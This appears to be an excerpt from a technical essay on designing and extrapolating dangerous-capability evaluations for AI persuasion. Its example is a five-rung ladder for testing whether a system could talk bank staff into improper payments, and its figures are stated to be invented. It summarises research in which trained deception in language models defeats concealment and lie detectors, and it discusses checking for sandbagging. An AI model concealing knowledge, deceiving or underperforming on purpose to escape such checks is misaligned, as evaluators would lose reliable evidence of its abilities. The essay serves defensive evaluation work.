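Success rates are hard to extrapolate because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ability on the logistic scale has no such limits. Suppose it rises by one unit whenever developers use ten times as much computing power for training. A model whose ability is four units below a task's difficulty succeeds 2% of the time, and its next four successors succeed 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% of the time. The success rate rises by more at each step, although ability rises by the same amount.

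Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used this idea to predict benchmark results. They studied 6,612 saved versions of models with up to 1 billion parameters and found that ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They could also estimate a model's ability from easy questions and predict its score on harder ones. This suggests that results on the lower rungs of a persuasion ladder might predict results on the higher rungs.

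However, Truong and colleagues had already calculated how hard the questions were from the results of other models in the same size range, so some of those models were as strong as the ones they wanted to predict. Nobody has results from equally strong models for a system stronger than all existing ones. The method also found no reliable trend on three of the ten benchmarks, apparently because their questions were all about equally difficult. A set of equally resistant opponents would have the same problem.

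For an extrapolation to hold, the new system has to face the same kind of people with the same request, time limit, stakes and scoring. The evaluator has to put as much effort into elicitation as before, and the system has to try as hard as earlier systems did. Training methods matter too, since a curve based on size alone would not have predicted the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o.

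Research on detecting deception shows how much a trend can depend on these conditions. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) told models to hide what they knew about a subject, then trained classifiers to detect the concealment from short stories the models wrote about other things. The classifiers were right up to 73% of the time for models with around 8 billion parameters, but did no better than chance for those above 70 billion. When the researchers trained models to hide the knowledge instead of telling them to, the classifiers could detect the concealment at every size tested.

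By contrast, the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested worked better on more capable models, but only when the models were prompted to lie. When the researchers instead trained a model to deceive, one detector's median accuracy fell from 85% to 52%, about the same as guessing. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that peer prediction, a method that scores answers by how well they help to predict other answers, resists deception better as the gap in ability widens. The paper's explanation is that a much weaker model has to rely more on what it is told, so its predictions differ more depending on whether the informant is honest or deceptive. An evaluator who knows only that the gap is growing therefore can't tell whether deception will become easier or harder to detect.

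Before trusting a curve beyond the best existing system, an evaluator should check whether the curve would have predicted that system's results. The evaluator sets those results aside, fits the curve to weaker models, and writes down a predicted range for each rung before looking at the results. Repeating this with earlier generations of models shows how often such predictions fail.

Roy's results would have failed this check. The target models became easier to influence as size increased up to 7 billion parameters, but the 14-billion-parameter model barely changed its views. An evaluator extending the earlier trend would have expected that model to be even easier to influence.

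Predictions also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the tested systems. Suppose an evaluator has tested four systems whose strengths are evenly spaced, and has measured each one's ability with a standard error of 0.3 units. If the trend is a straight line, the standard error of a prediction is about 0.4 units for the next system and 0.6 for one three steps ahead. A larger danger is that the trend does not stay straight. Passing the check for one step is good evidence about another step of the same size, but much weaker evidence about three. A threshold just beyond the best existing system might have no visible effect on the results of weaker ones.

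### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new system could talk bank staff into approving improper payments, but has no idea how persuasive the system is. The evaluator uses the five-rung ladder and has professional testers attempt it first. If the professionals have an ability of 0, their success rate on each rung gives that rung's difficulty. The figures here are invented.

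| Rung | Professionals' success | Difficulty | Expected success for a system with ability 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterested | 60% | −0.4 | 94% |
| Forewarned | 45% | 0.2 | 90% |
| Paid | 30% | 0.8 | 83% |
| Trained | 12% | 2.0 | 60% |
| Assisted | 5% | 2.9 | 37% |

An ability of 2.4 is about 420 Elo points above the professionals. A single number does not describe the system's ability if its results differ greatly from the expected pattern, for example if it does better with trained volunteers than with forewarned ones.

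**Elicitation.** The evaluator sets a budget before testing and uses a version of the system that doesn't refuse. A first team improves the prompts and tools on practice volunteers, then trains the system on its most successful conversations. The conversations must be long enough, because Smith and colleagues found that short ones brought out much less influence in their research test. A second team then tries to do better with the same budget. If it succeeds easily, the first team did not do enough. The evaluator also checks for sandbagging, for instance by training the system on the professionals' successful conversations.

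The evaluator writes down a stopping rule beforehand so that no one can stop as soon as the results look reassuring. The system has 20 conversations at each rung, then 80 more at the rung where its success rate is closest to 50%. If the true rate at that rung is near 50%, the 100 conversations give a standard error of about 0.2 units. If the system wins none of its first 20 conversations with uninterested volunteers, the evaluator continues at that rung until the system has a genuine success or reaches 300 failures.

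**Safety margin.** The developer wants the success rate against assisted staff to stay below 1%, even if later prompts and tools add three units of ability. Testing this directly would take about 6,000 conversations at the top rung without a success. At the bottom rung, after only 300 conversations without a success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system is at least 5 units below the professionals, and so about 7.9 below the top rung. An improvement of three units would still leave it 4.9 below the top rung, with a success rate there of about 0.7%.

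This shortcut works only if the rungs belong on one scale and the difficulty of the top rung is measured accurately. If the professionals succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts at the top rung, its difficulty would still be uncertain by about half a unit, so they should attempt it at least 400 times.

Suppose older systems have gained about one unit every six months from better prompts and tools. A three-unit margin would then last about 18 months, and a retest after nine months would leave about half of it unused. The evaluator should retest immediately if the developer trains the system further or adds a feature such as memory or voice, or if anyone discovers a much better way to use the system.

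| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| 300 failures with uninterested volunteers, and no sign of poor elicitation or sandbagging | A claim, until the retest, that the system is very unlikely to persuade staff like those tested |
| Successes on the lower rungs and none at the top | A lower bound on ability, but no claim of inability, because 20 failures at the top are consistent with a success rate of up to 14% |
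| About 50% success at one rung, with the other rungs as expected | An estimate of ability, and a comparison with the professionals |
| Success rates in an unexpected order | A separate statement about each rung, and no extrapolation |
| Nearly complete success at every rung | A lower bound only, and a need for harder targets; the developer should assume that the system can cause the harm |
| Failures with signs of sandbagging | No upper bound; any successes still count |

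Today's leading models would very probably persuade some of the uninterested volunteers, so their developers could not use this ladder to claim that the models lack this ability. They could still learn which defences reduce the models' success rate most. For example, if trained volunteers resisted no better than paid ones, the bank would do better to spend its money on the assistant or on a second approver for each payment than on training.
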